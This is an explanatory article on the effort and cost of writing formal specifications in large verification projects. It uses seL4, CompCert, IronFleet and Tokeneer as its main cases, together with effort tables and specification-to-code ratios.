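# The effort and cost of writing specifications in large formal verification projects

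## What counts as a specification, and what counts as its cost?

Formal verification is the practice of showing, by machine-checked proof or exhaustive search, that a computer system satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement in a formal language of what the system should do. People have to write the specification, and the effort this takes has drawn wider interest because some proposals for safe AI would let an AI system operate only with a proof, or a quantified guarantee, that it meets a formal safety specification. Records of this effort come from software verification, and most give a single figure for all the work, such as the 20 person-years behind the proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 (a person-year is the work of one person for one year). How much of such a figure went into the specification depends on what one counts as specification and what one counts as cost.

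### Specification, implementation and proof

In verification, "correct" means only that the implementation, the program being verified, satisfies its specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives the example of a function called "inc", which ought to add one to a whole number, but whose specification says only that it takes an integer and returns an integer. A version that subtracts one also meets that specification, so it is provably correct. At the other extreme is functional correctness, the property that an implementation does only what a full specification of its behaviour allows. Many projects prove something in between, such as a safety property (something bad never happens) or a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

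There are two main ways to establish any of these. In theorem proving, a person writes a proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (called Coq until 2025), and the software checks every step. The proof can be as intricate as the program requires. But Donaldson (2026), drawing on a career in the field, recalls in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that proofs can also become enormously long, and that nobody knows along the way how close the end is. Some tools, such as Dafny, automate part of this work by having a solver look for the proof after the programmer annotates the code. In model checking, the computer searches all the reachable states of a model, a simplified version of the system, for one that violates the stated property. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of steps that led there. The number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of components,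 which limits how large a model can be. People still write the model and the property by hand.

Most proofs about running systems rely on invariants, statements about a system's state that every operation must preserve. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a road under repair, where cars may travel in only one direction at a time. Let *n* be the number of cars on the stretch and *N* the most it can hold. One invariant is 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *N*. The operation "let a car enter from the east" adds one to *n*, and is allowed only when traffic is flowing from the east, a car is waiting there, and *n* < *N*. To verify the system, one shows that if the invariant holds before an operation, it still holds afterwards. Without the condition *n* < *N*, the proof would fail, because a full road could admit one more car.

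A designer can then add traffic lights to the model, with a new invariant that the lights at the two ends are never green at the same time, and prove that the more detailed system still obeys the original rules. This proved relation, in which the abstract description allows every behaviour of the detailed one, is called refinement. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used it to connect three descriptions of their kernel. In the top one, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. The middle one fixes the choice with priorities and queues, and the bottom one is the C code. The team called both upper layers specifications, although only the top one is limited to what the kernel does, while the middle one describes how it works. Anyone measuring the specification has to decide whether to include the middle layer.

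Every proof also depends on environment assumptions about hardware, users or the outside world. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code were correct. Such assumptions can become false after deployment even if the program does not change, for instance when an outside service changes the format of its replies. Identifying them is part of the specification work, because a theorem that the system behaves correctly under certain assumptions is of little use to someone who does not know those assumptions.

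### Sorting a list, in five conditions

Even a familiar task can take several attempts to specify. Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind seL4, works through the case of sorting in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog microkerneldude. A function receives a list of integers and should return the same integers in increasing order. For the input [1,0,1] the right answer is [0,1,1]. Heiser's specification has five conditions, and until the last is in place some wrong answer gets through:

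1. The output is a list of integers. The empty list passes.
2. The output is as long as the input. A function that returns [1,0,1] untouched passes.
3. No element is smaller than the one before it. A function that ignores the numbers it received and returns [0,1,2] passes.
4. Every element of the output occurs in the input. This excludes [0,1,2], because the input contains no 2, but [0,0,1] passes.
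5. Each integer occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input. The list [0,0,1] has one zero too many, and only [0,1,1] remains.

Conditions 1 to 4 are not enough even when all the numbers in the input are different, though Heiser says they are. For the input [3,1,2], the output [1,1,1] has the right length, never decreases, and contains only numbers from the input. The conditions would be enough for such inputs if condition 3 required each element to be strictly larger than the one before it. The mistake is a specification error, a place where the specification as written differs from what its author wanted, and an expert made it in passing on one of the best-understood problems in computing. Heiser did not try to write condition 5 even semi-formally because he expected to get it wrong.

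The sorting program stays the same as the specification grows. Someone could prove that it meets conditions 1 to 3 and truthfully call it verified. Proving conditions 1 to 4 takes more work, and proving all five takes much more. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes the general point that a specification can be good enough to verify one program and still be so permissive that it admits wrong ones. The proof software does not detect this because, as Donaldson points out, a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions behind it.

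Textbooks have a more compact version. *Sort*, a teaching chapter for Coq, defines a sorting algorithm as a function *f* such that, for every list *l*,

Permutation(*l*, *f*(*l*)) ∧ sorted(*f*(*l*)).

In words, the output is a rearrangement of the input, and it is in order. The permutation clause covers conditions 2, 4 and 5, so the complete specification has two clauses, compared with four in Heiser's incomplete one. Much of the length has moved into the library definition of a permutation.

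The chapter also offers several definitions of "sorted". One compares neighbouring elements, and another compares the elements at any two positions *i* < *j*. The two are equivalent, but proving a simple sorting program correct is significantly harder with the second. The choice of wording when drafting a specification can therefore change how much work the proof takes. That choice doesn't settle whether the specification is right, because the requirement it should match is an informal idea in somebody's mind. The chapter suggests writing the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent, which gives some reassurance but requires another proof.

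### Five items on the bill

The money and time spent on a verified system go into drafting the specification, correcting it, proving the code against it, building tools, and maintaining all of it.

Drafting a specification includes deciding what the system should do as well as writing it down. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Some practitioners described specification, rather than proof, as the bottleneck. Seven said it was hard to put requirements into formal terms, and five said it was hard to find properties that were strong enough to be worth proving but still feasible to prove. Eleven thought verification was workable only where the requirements are well defined, or of limited use where they are not. The interviews provide no figures for the hours spent on drafting. A drafting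 time recorded separately from the proof has to come from mathematics. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check an advanced theorem in Lean, a team of expert mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). That month covered only translation, and software teams often have no exact statement to translate.

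The effort of correcting a specification is harder to isolate. Some correction happens through review and trying the specification on test cases, though one practitioner interviewed by Brugger and colleagues found specifications harder to understand than code. Much of it happens during proof. Huang and colleagues describe how this worked for EiffelBase 2, a verified library of data structures. Developers wrote the code with its specification, ran the verifier, looked at what failed, changed either the code or the specification, and repeated the process. If a timesheet records all this work as "verification", it counts the time spent correcting the specification as time spent on proof.

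Proving means constructing the argument, along with whatever invariants and annotations it needs. Some of this work can be mistaken for specification, because invariants are formal statements too, but many are written only because the proof needs them. The limit on cars in the roadworks example is a requirement of the road authority, whereas a statement that every backward link in a list matches a forward link is needed only for the proof, so the effort of writing it should be counted as proof effort. Model checking changes this item more than the others because the machine does the searching. The human effort in a model-checking project is therefore much closer to the effort of writing and correcting the model and its properties.

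Tools include proof libraries, translators between languages, and formal definitions of the programming language itself. Verifying EiffelBase 2 took about 5 person-years, out of roughly 10 for the wider project on its verifier, AutoProof. Later users of a tool don't have to build it again, so a pioneering project's total effort overstates the effort that later projects should require.

Maintenance starts with the first change to the code. Twelve of the 29 practitioners mentioned the burden of keeping proofs up to date, and eight complained that proofs break after trivial edits. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how engineers build verified software, observes that weak maintenance methods discourage experts from changing a system they have verified. The cost therefore includes improvements that nobody makes, which totals in person-years leave out.

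### What a line count measures

When a project has not published hours for each item, line counts are the usual substitute. The specification-to-code ratio is lines of specification divided by lines of implementation, and the proof-to-code ratio uses lines of proof instead. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found strong linear relationships between person-weeks and lines of proof, both for projects and for individuals. In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues compared the parts of seL4's specifications and source code that belong to each function of its interface. After normalising the line counts, they again found strong relationships between the sizes. Both results come from one research group with settled writing habits, so they support using line counts within a team but not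 to compare groups.

Line counts in different languages are not directly comparable. Klein and colleagues reported that the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines in C and 15,000 once imported into Isabelle. Their top-level specification had 4,900 lines of Isabelle, so the specification-to-code ratio is 0.56 against the C text and 0.33 against the Isabelle version. Adding the 13,000-line middle layer makes the specification about twice as long as the C code. The ratio also depends on whether the code count includes the roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof left out. The date of a count matters too, since the project's proof files grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the seL4 team.

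Comparisons across projects magnify these differences. Huang and colleagues list a ratio of "specification/annotation" to implementation for many of the systems in their survey. The ratio is 100 for seL4, 1 for the CompCert compiler, and infinite for the CakeML compiler, on the grounds that CakeML's specification and proofs are also its implementation. For HACL\*, a cryptographic library, they give 3.3. The library has 801 lines of pure specification, 22,926 lines that mix code with proof, and 7,225 lines of C that a tool generated from them. Counting the first two figures as specification and dividing by the third gives 3.3. Counting only the 801 lines gives 0.11.

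Heiser wrote the sorting example to criticize the proof-to-code ratio in particular, because a team can lower that ratio by proving less. If the team drops condition 5, the proof shrinks while the code stays the same. A table in a peer-reviewed paper had made newer systems look much more efficient than seL4 because they had far fewer than its 20 lines of proof per line of code. The specification-to-code ratio has the same weakness, since a specification may be short because it is elegant, like the textbook's two clauses, or because it leaves something out. Corrections barely change either ratio. Changing ≤ to < in condition 3 corrects Heiser's remark about lists without repeats but adds no lines, however long the mistake took to find.

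## What did the seL4 specification cost?

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel kept small by leaving device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so a single fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales began the main design work in 2005 and finished the proof of functional correctness in July 2009. Besides its 8,700 lines of C, the kernel has 600 lines of assembly code. The team later published its effort task by task, with separate entries for writing specifications.

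### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team wrote the abstract specification by hand in Isabelle. For every operation a program can request from the kernel, the specification defines how the program encodes its arguments in binary, which errors it can get back, and what effect the request has. Numbers are 32-bit machine words, as in the kernel itself, but the data structures are plain sets, lists and trees. Where several outcomes are acceptable, the specification allows all of them. For example, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run.

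The executable specification also describes how the kernel does these things. A program on seL4 can use memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that gives it the right to do so, and the kernel records which capabilities derive from which others. This record is a tree in the abstract specification, but the executable specification makes it a doubly linked list that the kernel updates pointer by pointer, much as the C code does.

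The kernel's designers produced this second specification by writing a working prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language. A program then translated the prototype's 5,700 lines into 13,000 lines of Isabelle. The designers also connected the prototype to a hardware simulator, so they could run ordinary compiled programs on it and test the design before the C kernel existed. Programmers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, partly for speed and partly because the software needed to run Haskell is much bigger than the kernel.

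One refinement proof connects the abstract specification to the executable specification, and a second connects the executable specification to the C code.

### The effort, task by task

Klein, Andronick and colleagues published the figures below in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). They obtained those marked "counted" by analysing every contributor's effort week by week. The rest are rough estimates, which they described as conservative. A person-month is a twelfth of a person-year.

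| Work | Effort | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Kernel development** | **2.2 person-years** | estimate |
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years | estimate |
| C implementation | 2 person-months | estimate |
| **Correctness proof** | **20.5 person-years** | estimate |
| Reusable frameworks and tools | 9 person-years | estimate |
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months | estimate |
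| Executable specification | 3 person-months | estimate |
| First refinement proof (abstract to executable) | 8 person-years | estimate |
| Second refinement proof (executable to C) | 3 person-years | estimate |
| **Proof of an optimised message path** | **5 person-months** | counted |
| **Security proofs** | **4.1 person-years** | counted |
| Integrity | 7.4 person-months | counted |
| Scheduler update | 1.8 person-months | counted |
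| Making the specification deterministic and updating proofs | 18.5 person-months | counted |
| Confidentiality | 20.4 person-months | counted |
| **Proof about the compiled binary** | **2 person-years** | estimate |
| **capDL** | **2 person-years** | counted |
| capDL specification | 7.2 person-months | counted |
| Proof linking capDL to the abstract specification | 17.2 person-months | counted |

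The correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, or 246 person-months. Writing the abstract specification took 4 of those person-months, or 1.6%. The executable specification took another 3, all spent setting up the translator, so the two specifications together took 2.8%. Klein and colleagues calculated that developing and proving the kernel cost $362 per line of code. At the same rate, writing the abstract specification cost about $5 per line.

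The 20 person-years usually quoted for seL4 cover only the correctness proof. Designing and programming the kernel took another 2.2 person-years. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* put the whole project at around 25 person-years, including exploratory work and models that the team did not end up using. About 12 of the 25 were spent on verifying the kernel itself. The later proofs in the table bring the published total to about 31. The team contributed to the confusion when Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone's *Experience Report* gave 20 person-years as the effort for "the complete project".

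The share of effort spent drafting a specification depends heavily on how many tools a project has to build. Of seL4's 20.5 person-years, 9 went into frameworks, libraries and proof tools that later projects can reuse, and about 11 into proofs specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues expected that verifying another kernel in the same way would take 6 person-years. If its abstract specification also took four months to write, drafting would make up 5.6% of the total instead of seL4's 1.6%.

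### What the designers had already decided

The four months of drafting built on an earlier Haskell prototype. According to the *Experience Report*, the verification team wrote the abstract specification only when the design had begun to settle after several rounds of changes, and took much of the specification's structure from the prototype. The team therefore did not have to work from vague English documents or heavily optimised C code, and the designers had already made most of the decisions about what the kernel should do. Making those decisions is part of the cost of a specification, but the table includes that work in the 2 person-years for the prototype.

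Dividing the 2009 line counts by the effort gives rough rates of 240 lines per person-month for the Haskell prototype, 1,200 for the abstract specification and 4,350 for the C code. The exact ratios mean little, because the languages differ in how much a line contains and the Haskell figure includes documentation and testing. But the order is what one would expect if most of the thinking went into the prototype and the later descriptions could follow it.

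If the middle layer counts as specification, the prototype should therefore count too, which brings the specification work to 31 of the 272 person-months spent on kernel and proof together, or 11%. That figure probably overstates the effort due to verification alone, because the prototype also made the C code much quicker to write. SLOCCount, a tool that estimates effort from program size, predicts 4 person-years for a C program as large as seL4, whereas the prototype and the C code together took 2.2. Klein and colleagues concluded that writing the Haskell prototype first saved money, and they recommended doing so even in projects that do not plan a proof. SLOCCount uses a general formula, so the comparison is weak evidence for the size of the saving.

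### Corrections made during the proof

The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Klein and colleagues (2009) linked about half of these changes to bugs in the algorithms or the design. The team made the rest to simplify the proof, for example by rearranging functions so that the two specifications matched more closely. Other counts of the bugs differ slightly. The *Experience Report* gives "less than half", while Heiser's 2009 slides, *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs*, list about 150 bugs in the specification and another 150 in the design. By any of these counts, the proof exposed well over a hundred mistakes in a 4,900-line document.

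In *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, Cock, Klein and Sewell described the mistakes at an earlier stage, when the abstract specification had about 3,000 lines and the proof had taken 5 person-years. Most of the bugs were typos or copy-and-paste errors. There were far more of these in the abstract specification than in the executable one, because the team had run the executable specification as a program but had only type-checked the abstract one, which cannot run. About ten mistakes were conceptual, such as a missing check on what a user program passes to the kernel, or a side effect in the middle of an operation. These conceptual mistakes and most of the typos would have led to crashes or security holes.

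No separate figure exists for the effort of correcting these mistakes, because the team found and corrected them while working on the proof. It found some when a step of the proof failed. The *Experience Report* says that many others were found in discussion. When the proof needed a new invariant, the verifiers asked the designers whether it held and why. Sometimes the designers answered that the kernel never did a certain thing, which gave the verifiers a new fact to prove about the whole kernel. In other cases the discussion showed that the invariant was false and that something in the design had to change. The same hours went into understanding the kernel, finding invariants and correcting the specification, and the team recorded all of them as proof. About 80% of the 8 person-years on the first refinement went into invariants.

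The time spent on the 300 changes to the abstract specification is unknown. If each took an hour, the total would be about two person-months, half the original drafting time. If each took a day, including the discussion that led to it, the total would be about 15 person-months, nearly four times the drafting time. Either total could easily be included in the 8 person-years of proof without being noticed. The 1.6% is therefore a minimum for the share of effort spent getting the specification right, and the true share may be much higher.

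The second refinement proof led to 78 further changes in the two specifications, fewer than the first and of a different kind. Of these, 44 made the proof easier and 34 added implementation limits that users ought to know about, such as the maximum size of virtual address space identifiers. If the specification omits such a limit, the proof fails because the C code will refuse a request that the specification requires it to accept. Someone writing a specification in terms of sets and trees has little reason to think of these limits, which come from how the program packs data into machine words.

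The same proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that testing and student projects had already found. Fixing them counts as implementation effort. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that a programmer had forgotten to update after the specification changed. None involved a flawed algorithm, because the programmers had worked from a detailed design that the first proof had already corrected. Correcting the specifications therefore saved some effort later in the proof of the C code, which took 3 person-years compared with 8 for the first refinement.

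### Half the size or a third?

A refinement proof exposes disagreements between two descriptions, so it can still succeed if the abstract specification, the executable specification and the code all contain the same misunderstanding. Klein and colleagues acknowledged this in 2009 and answered in part that the abstract specification is much easier to examine than the code. They wrote that it is one third the size of the C code "in the same notation".

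Their "one third" counts the C code after its translation into Isabelle. Measured against the original C code, the share is 56%. Translation tends to lengthen a program. The C code grew by a factor of 1.7, and the Haskell prototype grew by a factor of 2.3 when another tool translated it. People wrote the abstract specification directly in Isabelle, so it did not grow in this way, and "one third" probably makes it look somewhat smaller than it is.

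The raw counts are more useful for estimating the effort of writing, because they measure what people typed. The "one third" figure is more relevant to the effort of reasoning about the kernel inside the proof assistant, which works on the translated version. Either way, a reviewer who wants to know whether seL4 does the right thing has 4,900 lines of formal definitions to read, and the 2014 paper warned that reading them is not enough to establish that the kernel enforces security. The paper recommended writing down the users' requirements as further formal properties and proving that the specification has them.

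### capDL

The team's later work followed that advice. Besides re-proving the kernel whenever it gained a feature, the team wrote several more specifications above the abstract one. These describe less of the kernel's behaviour, but their properties are closer to what users care about.

One of them grew out of capDL, short for capability distribution language. A capDL description lists the objects in a system, such as threads and areas of memory, and the capabilities each part of the system holds over them, which determine who may do what when the system starts. The team built a program that sets up a system from such a description, and proved the program's design correct. For that proof they needed to know how the kernel's operations affect capabilities, so they wrote a new specification of the kernel at this level. It omits details such as the contents of memory, but includes some forms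 of authority that the real kernel does not store as capabilities.

Writing this specification took 7.2 person-months and involved three main contributors. Proving that the abstract specification refines it took another 17.2 person-months, so drafting was 30% of the work on this layer. For the abstract specification, the closest comparison is between its four months of drafting and the 8 person-years spent on the first refinement, which puts drafting at 4%. Part of the difference is that the proof for this layer could use existing tools and did not have to deal with C or the details of an efficient implementation.

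But the capDL specification also took almost twice as long to write as the abstract one, although it describes less. The difference may come partly from the counting method, since the 7.2 months come from weekly records and the 4 months are an estimate. The capDL team also worked on the specification and the proof largely in parallel, verifying operations as they defined them, so some time spent on corrections may have been counted as writing. If so, the 30% is closer than the 4% to the full effort of producing a specification, though it comes from a single layer with an unusually experienced team.

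### A specification that allowed too much

The largest single recorded effort to rework a specification was for the proof of confidentiality, the property that no part of a system can learn information it has no right to read. The original specification was unsuitable for this proof because it left choices open.

Suppose a specification lets the kernel set a variable, visible to program A, to either 0 or 1. An implementation could set it to 0 if a secret belonging to program B is true, and to 1 if the secret is false. This code satisfies the specification but lets A read B's secret. Refinement can therefore transfer confidentiality from a specification to the code only if no implementation the specification permits leaks secrets. Any choice the specification leaves open blocks the proof if a program can observe its effect, even if the actual kernel makes that choice without leaking secrets.

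The seL4 specification deliberately left such choices open, which kept it short and let the implementers try different schedulers. To remove the choices without losing these benefits, the team replaced each one with a placeholder. The placeholders can be filled in to give either the original specification or a deterministic version, in which the choices follow simplified forms of the rules in the executable specification. The team then had to repair the first refinement proof so that it also held for the deterministic version.

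Rewriting the specification and updating the proofs took 18.5 person-months, which the table does not break down further. That is more than four times the effort of drafting the original specification and nearly as much as the confidentiality proofs, which took 20.4 person-months. The original specification had served its intended purpose of supporting a proof of functional correctness, so this work doesn't count as correcting a specification error.

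Another gap of this kind was the specification's assumption that a running program might change any memory accessible to user programs. This was safe for proving the kernel correct, but to show that one program cannot influence another, the team had to specify precisely which memory each program can reach, and add this to every layer. They also had to change the scheduler, in the code and in the specifications, so that its choice between isolated parts of the system would not depend on what those parts were doing.

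Even so, the specification saved far more work than revising it took. The confidentiality work took 40.7 person-months in total, or about 3.4 person-years, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a direct proof on the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years. The integrity proof, which shows that no program can modify what it has no authority to modify, needed no deterministic version of the specification. It took only 7.4 person-months, including the model of access rights that it relies on, and Klein and colleagues estimated a tenfold saving there. The optimised message path needed no new abstract specification. The team wrote an executable description of the fast code and proved that it behaves exactly like the slower path they had already verified. One engineer did this work in 5 person-months.

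## How much of the work on CompCert and other verified systems was specification?

CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into assembly code. Xavier Leroy led its development at the French research institute INRIA. It is in industrial use, and according to its website it qualified in March 2026 for flight software on ATR 42 and ATR 72 aircraft. CompCert's developers had much less to decide than the seL4 team, because C already had an international standard, while the seL4 team had to decide how a new kernel should behave before anyone could specify it.

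### What CompCert has to specify

CompCert's specification needs a formal semantics for C, which defines what every C program does when it runs. It also needs a semantics for assembly code and a statement that compiling a program preserves its behaviour.

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described a version that translated Clight, a large subset of C, into assembly code for PowerPC processors. Each semantics assigns behaviours to programs. A program may finish, run forever, or "go wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The behaviour also includes a record of the program's inputs and outputs. Write *S* ⇓ *B* for "program *S* runs with behaviour *B*", and Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) for "the compiler accepts *S* and produces *C*". The statement to prove is then that, for all programs *S* and *C* and every behaviour *B* that does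 not go wrong,

Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) ∧ *S* ⇓ *B* ⇒ *C* ⇓ *B*.

In words, if the compiler accepts a program and the program runs without going wrong, the compiled code behaves the same way. This form is sufficient because the source and target languages are deterministic, meaning that a program's inputs determine its behavior.

A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the statement, and Leroy left it to testing to show whether CompCert accepts useful programs. The statement also guarantees nothing about source programs that go wrong. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, a page by the company that markets the compiler, gives the example of a program that creates an array with places 0 and 1 and then writes to place 2. The theorem allows the compiled program to overwrite something important and continue unpredictably. It also allows the compiler to delete the write because nothing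 uses the array afterwards, so that the program ends normally.

### Why the top-level statement fits on one line

The theorem does not specify what any particular program is for, because that depends on the program being compiled. Leroy showed that if the source code satisfies a specification that rules out going wrong, then the compiled code satisfies it too. One proof therefore covers every such specification that anyone might write for a C program. An engineer who compiles a flight controller still has to specify how the aircraft should respond, and CompCert's figures do not include that effort.

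The remaining content comes from the definitions of the two languages, which the C standard and the processor's documentation had largely settled. Leroy's team still had to make some choices, because the standard leaves open the sizes of data types and the order of evaluation within an expression. The Clight semantics fixes both. The work continued for years. The project's release notes list full support for the "goto" statement in 2009, side effects inside expressions in 2010, and a formal semantics for bit fields, a way of packing small values together, in 2021. In 2013 the developers corrected the meaning of pointers just past the end of an array to match the standard.

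The parser, which turns the text of a program into a structured form, was harder to specify. Leroy asked in 2009 what the text of a program could mean, other than what the parser's output means. Without a separate definition, there was nothing to check the parser against. The version released in 2014 had a verified parser that used the grammar of C as its specification. The parser was generated from that grammar, together with a proof that it is correct.

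Leroy considered the semantics perhaps the most delicate part of CompCert to trust, since no proof can show that it agrees with a standard written in English or with the way programmers actually use C. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) also lists the modelling of the two languages among the places where a mistake could produce wrong code. To find and correct such mistakes, Leroy suggested having experts review the definitions, testing an executable version, and proving that they agree with an independently developed semantics, but he gave no figure for the effort involved.

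### Line counts, but no hours

AbsInt says CompCert has 100,000 lines of Coq and took six person-years. Leroy's 2009 article on an earlier version reports 42,000 lines and about three person-years. The project did not separately report the effort of writing the specification. Some newer projects don't report it separately either. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes four years of work on AuthV2, an Amazon program that decides whether to permit requests. A third of the effort went into "specification, proofs, and implementation", with no further breakdown.

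Of CompCert's 42,000 lines, 14% define the compiler itself, 10% define the languages, and 76% belong to the proof. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives a finer breakdown for the later stages of compilation, which took about 37,500 lines and about two person-years. Theorem statements and their supporting definitions make up 21% of those lines, and the proofs themselves 44%. The rest is 14% compiler code in Coq, 10% language definitions, 8% directives and custom proof commands, and 3% code in another language.

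The 10% figure is better than the 31% obtained by counting theorem statements as specification, because most of those statements, like many invariants, serve only the proof. Even the 10% includes more than a user has to trust. CompCert translates a program through eight intermediate languages, each with its own semantics, but the final theorem mentions only the first language, Clight, and the last, PowerPC assembly. Their definitions take 1,100 and 520 lines, together about 4% of the 42,000. A reviewer would also need to read some of the shared definitions of memory and machine arithmetic, which Leroy counted separately.

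These shares allow a rough guess at the effort. If each line of semantics took as long to write as any other line, the semantics would have taken 10% of three person-years, or 3.6 person-months. At the 1,200 lines per person-month estimated for seL4's abstract specification, the 4,200 lines of semantics would have taken 3.5 person-months. Neither figure accounts for time spent studying the C standard or correcting the definitions.

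The only direct evidence on timing comes from adapting CompCert to a second processor family, ARM. This took about three weeks, including the changes to the compiler and its proof. Reorganising the files to make room for further processors took another three weeks. Defining the ARM instructions was only part of the adaptation, so it must have taken less than three weeks. The PowerPC assembly semantics probably took longer, because the developers had no earlier version to copy from.

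### Specification-to-code ratios in six systems

Heiser listed the sizes of six verified systems on his blog, microkerneldude, and the last two columns below are derived from those sizes. His proof count for seL4 excludes automatically generated proofs, which many authors include when they quote 200,000 lines.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Specification-to-code ratio | Specification as share of all lines |
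|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 0.58 | 3% |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 0.22 | 1% |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 0.45 | 6% |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 0.50 | 8% |
| "XXX" | 500 | 600 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 10% |
| "YYY" | 4,600 | 2,300 | 11,000 | 0.50 | 13% |

The ratios range from about 0.2 to 1.2, but the teams proved different things. The seL4 proof covers the functional correctness of a general-purpose kernel. CertiKOS is also a kernel proved functionally correct. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) described an early version of it as a small hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine) built with a strong emphasis on modularity. SeKVM is a version of the hypervisor in Linux, and its main theorems are about keeping each virtual machine's data confidential and intact. Ironclad, from Microsoft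 Research, is a set of security-sensitive services verified down to their assembly code. "XXX" and "YYY" are Rust programs that Heiser left anonymous, so readers cannot find out what their specifications cover. One of them, a program of only about 500 lines, has the highest ratio in the table.

Even the comparison between seL4 and CertiKOS is uncertain. Their code is similar in size, but seL4's specification is 3.5 times as long. Heiser argues that seL4 is more complex, and that rival systems described as similar but simpler are less general or slower. But he helped create seL4, so he is not neutral. Part of the gap could also come from the two teams' different writing habits.

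In the last column, specification makes up 1% to 6% of the lines for the first three teams, which wrote their proofs by hand in a proof assistant. The share is 8% to 13% for the other three, which used tools that find much of the proof automatically. Their specifications are no longer than the others', but their proofs are much shorter. Automating proof can therefore raise the share of the work that goes into specification without making specification harder.

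### IronFleet

IronFleet, a later Microsoft Research project, verified two distributed systems. IronRSL keeps copies of a program running on different machines so that the service survives if one fails. IronKV stores data under keys and spreads it over many machines for speed. Hawblitzel and colleagues put the total effort at about 3.7 person-years for developing the method and building and verifying both systems. They did not report the time spent on specification.

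The top-level specification is 85 lines for IronRSL and 34 for IronKV. IronKV has to behave like a single table that starts empty. Each step either stores or deletes the value for a key, or looks up a value and leaves the table unchanged. IronRSL has to give the same outputs as one machine running the program. As with CompCert, this specification can be short because it refers to something familiar, and because the program that IronRSL runs determines the correct outputs.

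But these 119 lines are less than a tenth of the 1,400 lines of specification that a user has to trust to rely on the proofs. The largest part, 591 lines, describes the interface to the operating system and the network. Another 265 lines concern liveness, such as the guarantee that a client of IronRSL that keeps repeating a request eventually gets a reply. No such system can guarantee a reply under all conditions, so the team had to state assumptions about machine speed, message delays, the number of messages arriving at once, and clock accuracy. Most of the trusted specification therefore covers the environment and the conditions for making progress, rather than what the two systems are for.

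IronFleet has 5,114 lines of code and a specification-to-code ratio of 0.27. Hawblitzel and colleagues counted as proof the 1,928 lines that describe how the machines cooperate. These lines have much the same role as the middle layer of seL4, which the seL4 team called a specification. Counting them as specification would raise IronFleet's ratio to 0.65.

### Tokeneer

Tokeneer is a rare project that recorded its specification effort separately. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had built the original system to control access to a secure room and the computers inside it. As an experiment, the agency asked the British company Praxis to redevelop one component, the ID station at the door, using formal methods, and to measure the cost. The station reads a visitor's smartcard, checks the certificates on it, compares a fingerprint with the stored one, and unlocks the door if everything matches.

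A team of three, all working part-time, spent 260 person-days on the project. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, divided the effort as follows:

| Phase | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28.6 | 11% |
| Requirements | 26.0 | 10% |
| System specification | 31.2 | 12% |
| Design of core functions | 39.0 | 15% |
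| Core code and proof | 75.4 | 29% |
| System test | 10.4 | 4% |
| Support software and integration | 41.6 | 16% |
| Acceptance | 7.8 | 3% |

The Tokeneer specification took 12% of the project's effort, or about six weeks of one person's work. The team wrote it in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, with explanations in English. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2020) gives its length as 117 pages, or nearly four pages a day. Some of the work of deciding what the station should do was counted separately, under requirements. The two phases together took 57 person-days, or 22% of the effort.

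The specification's share depends on which work is counted. The table omits the time of the independent testers, who did much of the testing. Barnes and colleagues gave 25% as a more normal proportion for testing at Praxis. If testing had taken 25% of the total and the other work had stayed the same, the specification's share would have been about 9%. The 260 days also exclude the time of the customer's reviewers. The NSA paired people who knew the subject with someone fluent in Z, and found that a few days of good teaching were enough to learn to read the notation, but not to write it well.

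A more important reason for the high share is that the team proved much less than the seL4 team did. Barnes (2011) explains in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* that the proofs about the code covered the absence of run-time errors, such as numbers growing too large for their storage, and some of the security properties. The team did not prove that the code meets the whole Z specification, and relied on testing and review to check much of this. With a full proof, the specification would have taken just as long but made up a smaller share of the total effort.

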